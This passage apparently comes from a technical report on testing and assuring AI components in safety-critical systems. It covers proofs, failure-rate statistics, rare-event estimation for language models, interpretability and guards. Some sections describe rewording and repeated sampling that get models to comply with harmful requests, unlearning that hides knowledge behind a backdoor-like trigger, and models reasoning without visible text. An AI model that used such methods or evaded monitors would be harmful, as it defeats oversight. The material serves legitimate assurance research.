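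Researchers can also build the requirement into the network, as Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, did. They allowed no negative weights and used only activation functions that never decrease, so raising an input can never lower the estimate. For a box with easiest corner $a$ and hardest corner $b$, they then had to check only that $N(a) \ge f(b)$. Every other point $x$ in the box follows:

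$$N(x) \ge N(a) \ge f(b) \ge f(x)$$

They tried this on an aircraft function with six inputs. An ordinary network had a typical error of 3.3 and overestimated in 65.1 percent of tests. The guaranteed network overestimated in all of them, but its typical error was 309.3, probably because the boxes were wide. The method used 150,000 points, only about seven values for each of the six inputs, and the network has to exceed the highest value in each box even at the corner where the function is lowest. A network trained to aim 300 too high had about the same error and also never underestimated in the tests, but there was no proof that it never would.

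The proof relates the network to the reference model, so it can't correct an error in that model. If the model underestimates the stopping distance on a flooded runway, the network may do so too. Ducoffe also warned that verifiers can have bugs, and that a proved property isn't guaranteed to hold after engineers convert the network into on-board software. But the proof covers the whole stated range of landing conditions, and engineers already know how to check a braking model against real landings.

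### How far proof reaches towards language models

Language models are at the opposite extreme, with a vast number of possible inputs and no short list of factors. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) write that existing formal methods cannot readily be applied to language models, partly because of the number of inputs and outputs and partly because these models generate text by random sampling.

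Researchers have applied bound propagation to small, old models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and tries to certify that its choice of the next *token* (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. With a safety multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54 percent of 50 samples within a radius of 0.002, but some of the certificates were wrong. A multiplier of 2 removed the errors found in the checks and lowered the rate to 40 percent. Because researchers have to choose the multiplier by experiment, the result is weaker than a strict proof. Replacing a word would also normally change the numbers by far more than 0.002.

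Proofs about much larger models are possible if the prompt stays fixed. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the possible replies form a tree, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores this tree, starting with the most probable branches. A separate program checks whether each finished reply meets a failure criterion, such as containing a private email address.

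Suppose that, of the replies explored so far, acceptable ones have a total probability of 85 percent and violations 6 percent, leaving 9 percent unexplored. The chance of a violation is then between 6 percent, if none of the unexplored replies are violations, and 15 percent, if all of them are. Exploring more replies narrows this range. Nazeri and colleagues calculate only the lower limit, which can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe.

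Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts designed to provoke bad replies. They called a prompt safe if the chance of a violation was at most 10 percent. When they tested Qwen3-4B for toxic language, they proved 142 of 300 prompts safe and 54 risky, and could not decide the other 104. For insecure code, 143 remained undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

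A 10 percent chance of a violation is a very weak standard for a safety-critical system. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, and longer replies require more computation, whereas an AI agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts. Most importantly, each proof covers only one prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, and an attacker can choose any of them. Wadhwa and colleagues used statistics on a random sample of prompts to draw conclusions about more than one prompt at a time.

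## Estimating how often failures occur

Testers who can't find the worst case or prove a limit on it can still estimate how often the component fails. They draw stimuli at random from its *operational profile*, the frequency of each kind of stimulus in real use, and count the failures. They don't need to know which stimuli are harder or how abruptly the response changes between them, because a random sample includes each kind about as often as real use does.

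### Testing without a failure

Suppose a component fails on a share $p$ of the stimuli it meets. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough passes to make this chance 5 percent or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 tests without a failure. When $p$ is small, the number of tests is close to $3/p$, so a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

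As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95 percent figure means that if the failure rate were above the bound, testers would have had at most a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the bound. To claim that, testers would need a *prior*, a judgement made before the tests about which failure rates are likely.

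Testers can still support the claim if one test fails, but they need 4,742 tests instead of 2,995. They have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If they plan for none and extend the test whenever one occurs, they give the component two chances to pass, which lowers their real confidence below 95 percent.

The tests must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from a car's camera, at 30 frames a second, cover 100 seconds on one street. A network that recognises a pedestrian in one frame will probably recognise the same pedestrian in the next, so the frames are closer to one test than to 3,000.

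### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none should occur in the whole life of an aircraft type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which requires a failure rate of about one in a billion hours. The 2025 revision explains why testing alone cannot establish such a rate.

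If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failing is only about 50 percent. One way to derive this is to assume that every failure rate $\lambda$ seemed equally plausible before the test. The chance of $m$ more hours without a failure is then

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(n+m)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda} = \frac{n}{n+m},$$

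which is one half when $m = n$. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore take a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies of the system running at once, the test would still last more than a century.

Cars need less evidence, but still a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby give the rate of fatal accidents in the United States as a little over 10 per billion miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car has fewer than one fatal accident per billion miles, testers would need three billion miles without one. The 3,871 cars in Waymo's roadworks recall would take about three years to drive that far, even at an average of 30 miles per hour day and night. By then the company would probably have changed the software many times, and results for one version don't automatically apply to the next.

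Bloomfield and Rushby consider even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 hard to demonstrate by testing. Testers need an accurate operational profile, a test environment that matches the real one, and a reliable way to tell a pass from a failure. They also have to show that the future will resemble the past.

### Confidence before testing

Aircraft makers meet the one-in-a-billion requirement by testing and by examining the design until they are confident that it contains few or no faults. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this confidence with the test results.

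Let $\theta$ be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the system has no faults. If it does have faults, let $q$ be the chance that it gets through one hour without failing. After $n$ hours without a failure, the probability of $m$ more is

$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)\,q^{\,n+m}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,q^{\,n}}.$$

Nobody knows $q$, so the engineers use the value that gives the lowest result, which is why the method is called conservative. With $\theta = 0.95$ and $m = 10n$, that result is 96.4 percent. An hour of testing now supports a prediction about ten hours of use, which agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's figure. But the engineers were 95 percent confident before the test began, so most of the assurance comes from their study of the design.

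Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the required testing further by making the claim in stages. A new system may need to run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few copies are in service. Supporting a claim about that year takes 10,000 hours of testing, and the year's experience then supports a claim about the second. They acknowledge that this plan exposes early users to more risk than later ones, but consider the risk tolerable. They also agree with the safety engineer Philip Koopman that such a plan is unsound if it starts from test results alone, without justified confidence in the design.

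For an AI component, that confidence is hard to justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect a self-driving car's software to be free of faults, since it relies on imperfect machine learning. $\theta$ is therefore zero, and the formula reduces to $q^m$, which can be as low as zero. Without prior confidence, the most cautious interpretation of any number of passed tests is that the component passed them by luck.

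Engineers can start from a weaker belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the least favourable one. Suppose engineers have some confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 tests, and want to be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. The least favourable prior places the good outcome at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the bad one just above 1 in 1,000:

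| Confidence before testing | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| No prior (the zero-failure rule) | 2,995 |

Engineers who start with strong confidence in a system can skip most of the tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that such confidence could reduce the road testing of self-driving cars to a feasible distance. Engineers who start with only 50 percent confidence need more tests than the simple rule requires.

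For a conventional program, engineers can reach 90 percent confidence by studying how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI components, because developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment and can't trace it in detail. Good results from an earlier version might help. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have extended the method to software that changes, assuming each change is an improvement. Retraining can break that assumption by creating new failures. Engineers can also rely on a simpler guard that checks the component, and then they need less evidence about the component itself.

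### Testing rare conditions more often

Random tests mostly repeat ordinary conditions. *Importance sampling* tests rare, difficult conditions more often and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of stimulus $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests, each failure counts with the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

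Suppose a car spends 1 percent of its driving time in fog at night, where its pedestrian detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians. In 10,000 random tests, testers would expect about 100 in fog and two misses there. Such a small count could easily have been zero or five. If they run half the tests in fog instead, the results might look like this:

| | Fog at night | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
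| Share of real driving | 1% | 99% |
| Tests | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Misses | 100 | 0 |
| Weight of each miss | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |

The estimate is $100 \times 0.02 / 10{,}000$, or 1 in 5,000. Without the weights it would be 1 in 100, which is 50 times too high. The typical error falls from about 70 percent of the estimate to about 10 percent with the same number of tests.

The method depends on guessing correctly where the failures are. A single miss in other conditions would have a weight of 1.98 and almost double the estimate. Testers can limit such jumps by drawing a fixed share of the tests from ordinary use, which caps the weights.

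Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, used that ceiling to prove an upper bound on the failure rate. They tested the method on simulated cruise control, starting from a set of speeds and distances that was supposed to be safe. The set assumed the car would brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car braked at only 3. It crashed from 0.845 percent of the starting points, nearly all close to the edge of the set. A statistical model located this region after a series of trial runs, and the bound then approached the true rate much faster than a bound from random tests.

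Importance sampling gave only a small gain for a simulated drone with 12 variables. After a million tests, the bound was 1.38 percent with it and 1.43 percent without it, while the true rate was about 1.37 percent. The statistical model missed some of the failures. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a plain-language account of the same work, adds that any such bound holds only if the simulator and the operational profile are accurate.

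### Why hard cases alone give no failure rate

Suppose the testers had run only the 5,000 tests in fog. They would know that the detector misses about 2 percent of pedestrians there, which contributes 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. They would know nothing about the other 99 percent of driving, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.02 percent to just over 99 percent. Weighting can't fix this, because there are no results to weight for conditions that were never tested.

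In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) also point out that testing only the worst cases doesn't give the failure rate that random sampling would, and that even importance sampling has to include some plainly safe cases.

If testers knew that fog was harder for the detector than every other condition, they could use the reasoning behind worst-case testing to conclude that the overall failure rate is at most about 2 percent.

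The score on a hard test suite also depends heavily on how the suite was built. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adds difficult images to a test set and treats a drop in measured performance as a sign that the new images are useful. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in a stop-sign detector, but the lower score depends as much on the choice of images as on the detector.

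### Rare replies from language models

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request a thousand times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most probable reply, but it complied at least once with 74.0 percent when it answered each request 10,000 times.

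Generating ten thousand replies per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by *steering* it, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations while it generates text. They weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the steered model gives a reply once in 100 attempts and the original once in 100,000, the reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates mostly agreed with those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

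The wording of a request greatly affected the failure rate. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of replying harmfully to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. With the most effective of 25 harmless-looking rewordings, the chance was 19 percent. A failure rate measured with one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

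The lowest estimates are uncertain, because Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 ordinary replies, too few to confirm a rate of one in a million. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that existing estimators can be biased or return zero for the rarest failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need a second one. They keep shifting effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure.

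### Extrapolating from the largest values

Importance sampling requires observing some failures, but *extreme value theory* can work without any if testers measure how close each test came to failing. It was developed for problems such as predicting the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Testers choose a high threshold $u$ and look only at the results above it. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that such a result exceeds the threshold by more than $t$ is approximately

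$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi t}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Fitting the formula to the data gives the scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$. If $\xi$ is negative, no result can exceed the threshold by more than $\sigma/|\xi|$, so the fit gives an estimate of the worst case. If $\xi$ is zero, larger results become exponentially rarer but have no upper limit. If $\xi$ is positive, extreme results are more common. If $\xi$ is 1 or more, the average excess is infinite and the method can't guarantee anything.

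Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, illustrate the method with a server that applies filters to photographs. They fitted the formula using 419 response times and predicted the slowest response in a longer run:

| Further requests | Predicted slowest response | 95% range | Actual slowest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.0 s | 15.4–16.7 s | 16.7 s |
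| 1,000 | 16.3 s | 15.5–17.0 s | 16.7 s |
| 2,000 | 16.5 s | 15.4–17.7 s | 16.8 s |
| 4,000 | 16.9 s | 15.4–18.4 s | 17.2 s |

Every actual value is within the range, but every prediction is too low. The four rows overlap, so they amount to little more than one test. In larger experiments, 57 percent of predictions were accurate for the training time of machine-learning algorithms, and 75 percent were accurate for neural networks controlling simulated machines.

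The method assumes that extreme results follow the same pattern as large ones. If there is a separate weakness that no test has triggered, the data won't show it. For example, the electronics that withstood 100 V/m at one modulation failed at 0.01 V/m at another, and measurements at the first modulation would not have predicted this.

### Anthropic's forecasts of rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied extreme value theory to language models. They wanted to predict from a few hundred test queries what would happen over tens of thousands.

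They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This gives useful information even when the model behaves well in every test, because a query with a chance of 1 in 1,000 is more worrying than one with a chance of 1 in a billion. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Their forecast assumes that

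$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

with the constants $C$ and $k$ fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that in a test of 100 queries, $-\ln Q$ is 20 for one query in 10 and 10 for one query in 100. It halves with each tenfold increase in $n$, so the forecast continues like this:

| One query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000002% | Measured |
| 100 | 0.005% | Measured |
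| 1,000 | 0.7% | Forecast |
| 10,000 | 8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 29% | Forecast |

The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

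The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the figure for those within a factor of ten, the 28 percent that missed by more must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

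Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because this takes little computation. Angell and colleagues criticise this shortcut because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

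Researchers forecast whether a business customer's instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, would lead the model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

None of the forecasts covered more than a thousand times as many queries as the test, but popular models answer billions of queries a day. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their habits or when attackers learn from failed attempts.

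### Describing the operating conditions as probabilities

Every estimate of a failure rate depends on the operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7 percent, which either tester could have calculated by reweighting their results.

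An operational design domain normally lists the conditions a system may encounter, and Wiesbrock adds how likely each one is. For a driverless train, engineers enter the shares of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines, the range of weather, and the likely signals and crossings. They also describe how conditions are related, for instance that high-speed lines tend to have long, gentle curves. A program combines these entries into one probability distribution and draws test scenes from it. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly divide the conditions into classes systematically enough for the failure rate to be the same throughout each class.

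The published railway model is a demonstration. It assumes that many features are evenly distributed and leaves out some obvious connections, such as drivers slowing down near a crossing. Wiesbrock reports from earlier experiments that even a rough profile gave better estimates than combinatorial tests.

An overall failure rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a train is allowed to fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. If it fails to detect one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin, and the groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that testers must check each group separately. By the zero-failure rule, each group would need about 300 million tests.

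If the profile is wrong, the estimate is wrong even when every test result is right. With $\pi_k$ for the share of condition $k$ in real use and $p_k$ for the failure rate in it, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_k \pi_k\, p_k.$$

If the car from the earlier example moves to a coast where it spends 3 percent of its time in fog instead of 1 percent, its rate of missed pedestrians triples, although the detector hasn't changed. Testers can correct for this if they know the new share, but not for conditions that the profile leaves out. If one stimulus in 10,000 is of a kind nobody listed, and the component fails on all of them, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, even if the tests support a claim of 1 in a million.

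### Failure rates or worst cases

Some engineers regard a low failure rate as the right goal and the worst case as a distraction. Wiesbrock argues that counterexamples to an AI system can always be found, so a single one proves little, and that users may be satisfied with one error in 10,000. People already accept aircraft and human drivers on this basis. For many networks, the worst case within a broad set of images is a completely wrong answer, so knowing it doesn't help anyone choose between a good network and a poor one.

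Failure rates are also useful for designing the rest of the system. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk from obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. Their design uses three camera-based modules, each with two channels, and the train falls back to a safe state if the modules disagree. They calculated fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours at speeds up to 120 km/h.

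That calculation requires the channels to fail independently. Suppose two detectors each miss 2 percent of pedestrians in fog and none elsewhere, and fog makes up 1 percent of driving. Each has an overall miss rate of 1 in 5,000. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both miss the same pedestrian once in 25 million cases. But both face the fog at the same time, so the true figure is $0.01 \times 0.02^2$, or once in 250,000. A search for conditions in which both detectors fail would reveal this connection, which can't be seen from their separate failure rates.

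A failure rate is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, because attackers don't sample from normal use. Someone who finds the one input in a billion that defeats a system can use it every time. Attackers can also repeat a request. If a language model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying, it has a 95 percent chance of complying at least once in 30,000 attempts. Attackers can also try rewordings like those that raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply about 200,000-fold. A developer can estimate how long an attacker trying inputs at random would need, but one using a guided search may need far less time.

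Failure rates are also inadequate when a rare failure is extremely costly. Suppose a system makes one mistake costing $100 once in 1,000 uses, and another costing $10 billion once in a billion uses. The common mistake accounts for nearly all the failures but only 10 cents of expected damage per use, compared with $10 for the rare one. Testers would learn a good deal about the common mistake from 3,000 tests, but almost nothing about the rare one. Ruling out the rare mistake at that rate would take three billion tests.

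Testers could count only the serious failures and set a stricter limit for them, as aviation does. But even a very strict limit may be inadequate when a component is widely used. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if a billion people run AI agents continuously, a failure with a probability of one in a billion can still happen many times. A low average failure rate is also not very reassuring if a single failure would be irreversible. When engineers can't show that such a failure is rare enough, they can try to make it less harmful by limiting what the component can do.

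## Learning what drives the system, and limiting what it can do

A single worst-case test can work for a system with an AI component if testers find out what drives the component's decisions, because they can then identify which stimuli are hardest. It can also work if engineers design the system so that its worst response depends on parts they already understand, such as brakes.

### Obtaining a model of the decisions

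Porter and colleagues describe a procedure for building a response model of a decision-making system. Testers obtain a model of how the system decides, use it to predict what the system will do in new conditions, and then try to prove the predictions wrong.

If programmers wrote explicit rules for the system, testers can read them to learn what drives its behavior. For a neural network, testers usually have to vary parts of the input and record how the output changes. For example, they might cover one region of a camera image at a time and note which region affects the network's answer most.

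Learning what drives the system takes a lot of realistic data. Recordings from real missions are suitable for a network that only labels images. They are less useful for a drone that flies closer when it can't recognise an object, because the recording doesn't include the closer view.

Testers may also lack the access they need to understand a system, even when its developers understand it well. Porter and colleagues reported in 2020 that the military programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to let them attach instruments. Porter and colleagues want the US military to obtain rights to the decision software and its data.

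Once testers have a model, they can sometimes reject the system without further tests. Suppose they find that a car locates the edge of the road by looking for painted lines. If the model is accurate, the car will fail on a dirt road. Its developers need to redesign it if it has to drive on dirt roads.

### Tests that could prove the model wrong

Testers learn more from a test when rival models predict different results. Suppose they think it equally likely that the car from the road-edge example looks for the end of the paving or for a rise in the ground. Both rules predict that the car will stay on a road with kerbs, so a thousand successful runs there would leave the odds even.

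Now suppose the testers try a road that is level with the field beside it. They estimate that the car has a 95 percent chance of staying on this road if it looks for the end of the paving, and a 5 percent chance if it looks for a rise. If it stays on, the probability that it looks for the end of the paving becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95.$$

The testers have learned more from this one run than from the previous thousand. If they had believed the car looks for a rise, this success would be evidence against their model, just as an unexpected crash would be.

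The calculation assumes that one of the two rules is correct. A car that looks for a change of colour between tarmac and grass would also pass on the level road, and testers who hadn't thought of that rule would become confident in the wrong model.

A wrong prediction can also have an ordinary cause, such as a dirty lens or a faulty steering motor. So Porter and colleagues want systems to record their inputs and, ideally, the intermediate steps of their decisions, so that testers can tell a broken part from a mistaken response model. They expect testers to revise the model several times. They present the procedure as a roadmap, with many technical details still to be worked out.

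### Simulators and the factors that matter

Testers would run many of these tests in a simulator, because live tests are expensive and some are dangerous. No simulator reproduces everything in the physical world, so testers have to check that theirs reproduces the factors that matter to the system. For a black box, they don't yet know what those factors are, and they can't rely on the simulator to find them until they have validated it.

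Live tests would avoid this problem, but testers first need evidence that the system is safe enough to run on a test range. Some teams have tried scanning a whole range with lasers and reproducing it in detail in simulation. According to Porter and colleagues, this takes a lot of effort, the simulation may run slower than real time, and it covers only the conditions found at that location.

Testers usually compromise by working in stages. They use simulations to justify a few restricted live tests, then use the results to correct both the simulator and the response model. The next simulations are used to justify slightly riskier live tests. Porter and colleagues also suggest estimating, for each set of conditions, how likely the simulator is to match reality closely enough.

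This is a sensible way to manage the risk, but it doesn't fully remove the circular problem. If neither the simulator nor the test range contains a cliff, the car that looks for a rise in the ground can pass every stage.

### Evidence from inside the network

*Interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings, is another source of evidence about what drives its decisions. It can reveal problems that don't show up in test scores.

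*Unlearning* is extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model. If the model then does badly on questions about hacking, the unlearning appears to have worked. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that developers had trained to forget cybersecurity material. They wanted to know how the training lowered the models' scores and whether the models still contained the facts.

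They studied individual neurons. When a neuron of the kind they examined activates, it adds

$$a_i(x)\,v_i$$

to the model's internal state. Here $a_i(x)$ is the strength of the activation on input $x$, and $v_i$ is a list of numbers that stays the same for every input. Researchers can therefore find out which texts activate the neuron and how its contribution affects the output. Comparing each neuron before and after the extra training shows what the training changed.

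Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge without removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. If that is right, a low score may mean only that the questions activated the trigger. This would give testers a reason to look for questions that avoid the trigger, which the low score alone would not.

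The method has limits even as a source of clues. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The evidence also comes from open-weight models, in which researchers can examine every neuron.

The Anthropic team that studies the inside of Claude models once hoped to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them down into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses monitors built on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,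 described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

Such tools are becoming more necessary because reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to about how the model reached a decision. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also investigates incidents in which models have misbehaved, and tries to find out which features of the situation drove the models' decisions. Testers would like to know these factors in advance, but investigators find them only after the failure.

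Interpretability can give testers good reasons to add a test, but it can't yet justify skipping one in the way that understanding a wing's mechanics can.

### Narrow operating domains

Engineers who can't explain a component's behavior can still restrict the situations it is exposed to. The worst case in a subset of situations is never worse than the worst case in the full set, and testers have less to search.

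A restriction helps only if the system stays within it. A fence, a clock or limited battery power can enforce some restrictions without any AI. A rule against driving in heavy rain needs a rain sensor, and a rule against driving near unusual vehicles might need another AI component to recognise them.

Porter and colleagues suggest starting with the least risky capability and widening the domain as evidence accumulates. In their example, a robot clearing minefields might choose its own path and identify mines while a person decides whether to disarm them. The robot would also record what it would have decided, so that testers could compare its decisions with the person's before giving it more freedom.

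Once users have a system, they may use it outside its domain. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb that engineers designed to destroy fixed targets such as buildings. When operators needed to hit moving vehicles, they developed techniques for using the same bomb. The department expects similar pressure on autonomous systems. Commanders may need a vehicle designed for well-marked American roads to drive on roads with no markings at all. The earlier test results would be of little use for predicting how it will behave there.

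### Modules with meaningful connections

Engineers can also divide a system into modules that pass one another information with a known meaning. Porter and colleagues sketch a vision system in which one network turns pixels into edges, and further modules turn edges into corners, corners into shapes and shapes into recognised objects. Testers may not know how a module works, but they know what its inputs and outputs represent, so they can create inputs for it directly.

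This can make the worst case much easier to find. A braking module that receives only a distance and a speed has far fewer possible inputs than one that receives camera images. With distances up to 200 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, both in steps of one, there are 6,000 combinations. If the module uses written rules or physics, testers can also rank these combinations by difficulty.

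Modules that work separately can fail together. If five modules in a chain each give the right output 99 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 95 percent of the time. An error early in the chain can also give the next module an input that nobody tested it on.

Porter and colleagues therefore recommend testing each module alone, then in longer and longer chains. Testers build these chains forwards from the first module and also backwards from the last. This shows where errors build up and reveals behaviour that appears only when modules interact.

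Developers have reason to resist a modular design, because one large network is often easier to optimise than a chain of modules, and systems made entirely of written rules usually perform worse on the tasks developers now use AI for. Putting small networks inside the modules keeps some of the large network's performance while giving testers places to look and intervene.

### A guard that limits speed

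A *guard* is a simpler mechanism that checks or overrides the AI component's output, and that engineers can assure separately. Suppose an AI component requests a speed for a car. A guard passes the request on only if the car could still stop within the clear road ahead. If the clear distance is $c$, the stopping-distance formula requires

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \le c,$$

where $t$ is now the delay before the guard's braking takes effect. The highest permitted speed is therefore

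$$v_{\max} = \mu g\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2c}{\mu g}} - t\right).$$

With 60 metres of clear road, friction of 0.4 and a delay of one second, this gives

$$v_{\max} = 3.92 \times \left(\sqrt{31.6} - 1\right) \approx 18 \text{ metres per second},$$

or about 65 km/h. If the component requests less, the car drives at the requested speed. If it requests more, the car drives at 18 metres per second.

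Testers can now replace the AI component with a few lines of code that always request the highest possible speed. Any other request would lead to the same speed or a lower one, and the car stops sooner from a lower speed. Testers therefore know the worst request, whatever the component learned in training and however retraining changes it.

As the car approaches an obstacle, the clear distance shrinks and the limit falls:

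| Clear road ahead | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 60 m | 65 km/h |
| 40 m | 51 km/h |
| 20 m | 33 km/h |
| 10 m | 21 km/h |

The replacement code keeps requesting full speed all the way to the obstacle, so the test also checks whether the guard brakes in time. For this to work, the guard must control both the brakes and the motor, and the component must be able to reach them only through the guard.

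The guard has its own worst case, but testers can find it with ordinary physics. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car braking from the 60-metre limit would need about 186 metres to stop. Testers therefore have to check how the guard estimates friction, or keep the car off icy roads.

The guard also protects only against the behaviour it limits. The component could still steer the car off a bridge at a permitted speed, so steering needs a guard too. Sometimes the worst case is a sequence of requests that are each permitted. If a guard stops an AI agent from paying out more than $500 at a time, the agent can still pay out $500,000 in a thousand payments, unless the guard also limits the total.

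Limits like these can restrict the system even when there is no danger. The road may be clear for a kilometre, but if the guard can confirm only the first 60 metres, the car stays at 65 km/h. To allow 108 km/h in the same conditions, the guard would have to confirm about 145 metres.

### When the guard needs AI to perceive the world

The speed limit is only as reliable as the measurement of the clear road. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that in many systems it is difficult to build a guard that doesn't itself depend on AI to perceive its surroundings, including other vehicles. Recognising everything that might be in the way is harder than calculating a safe speed, which is simple.

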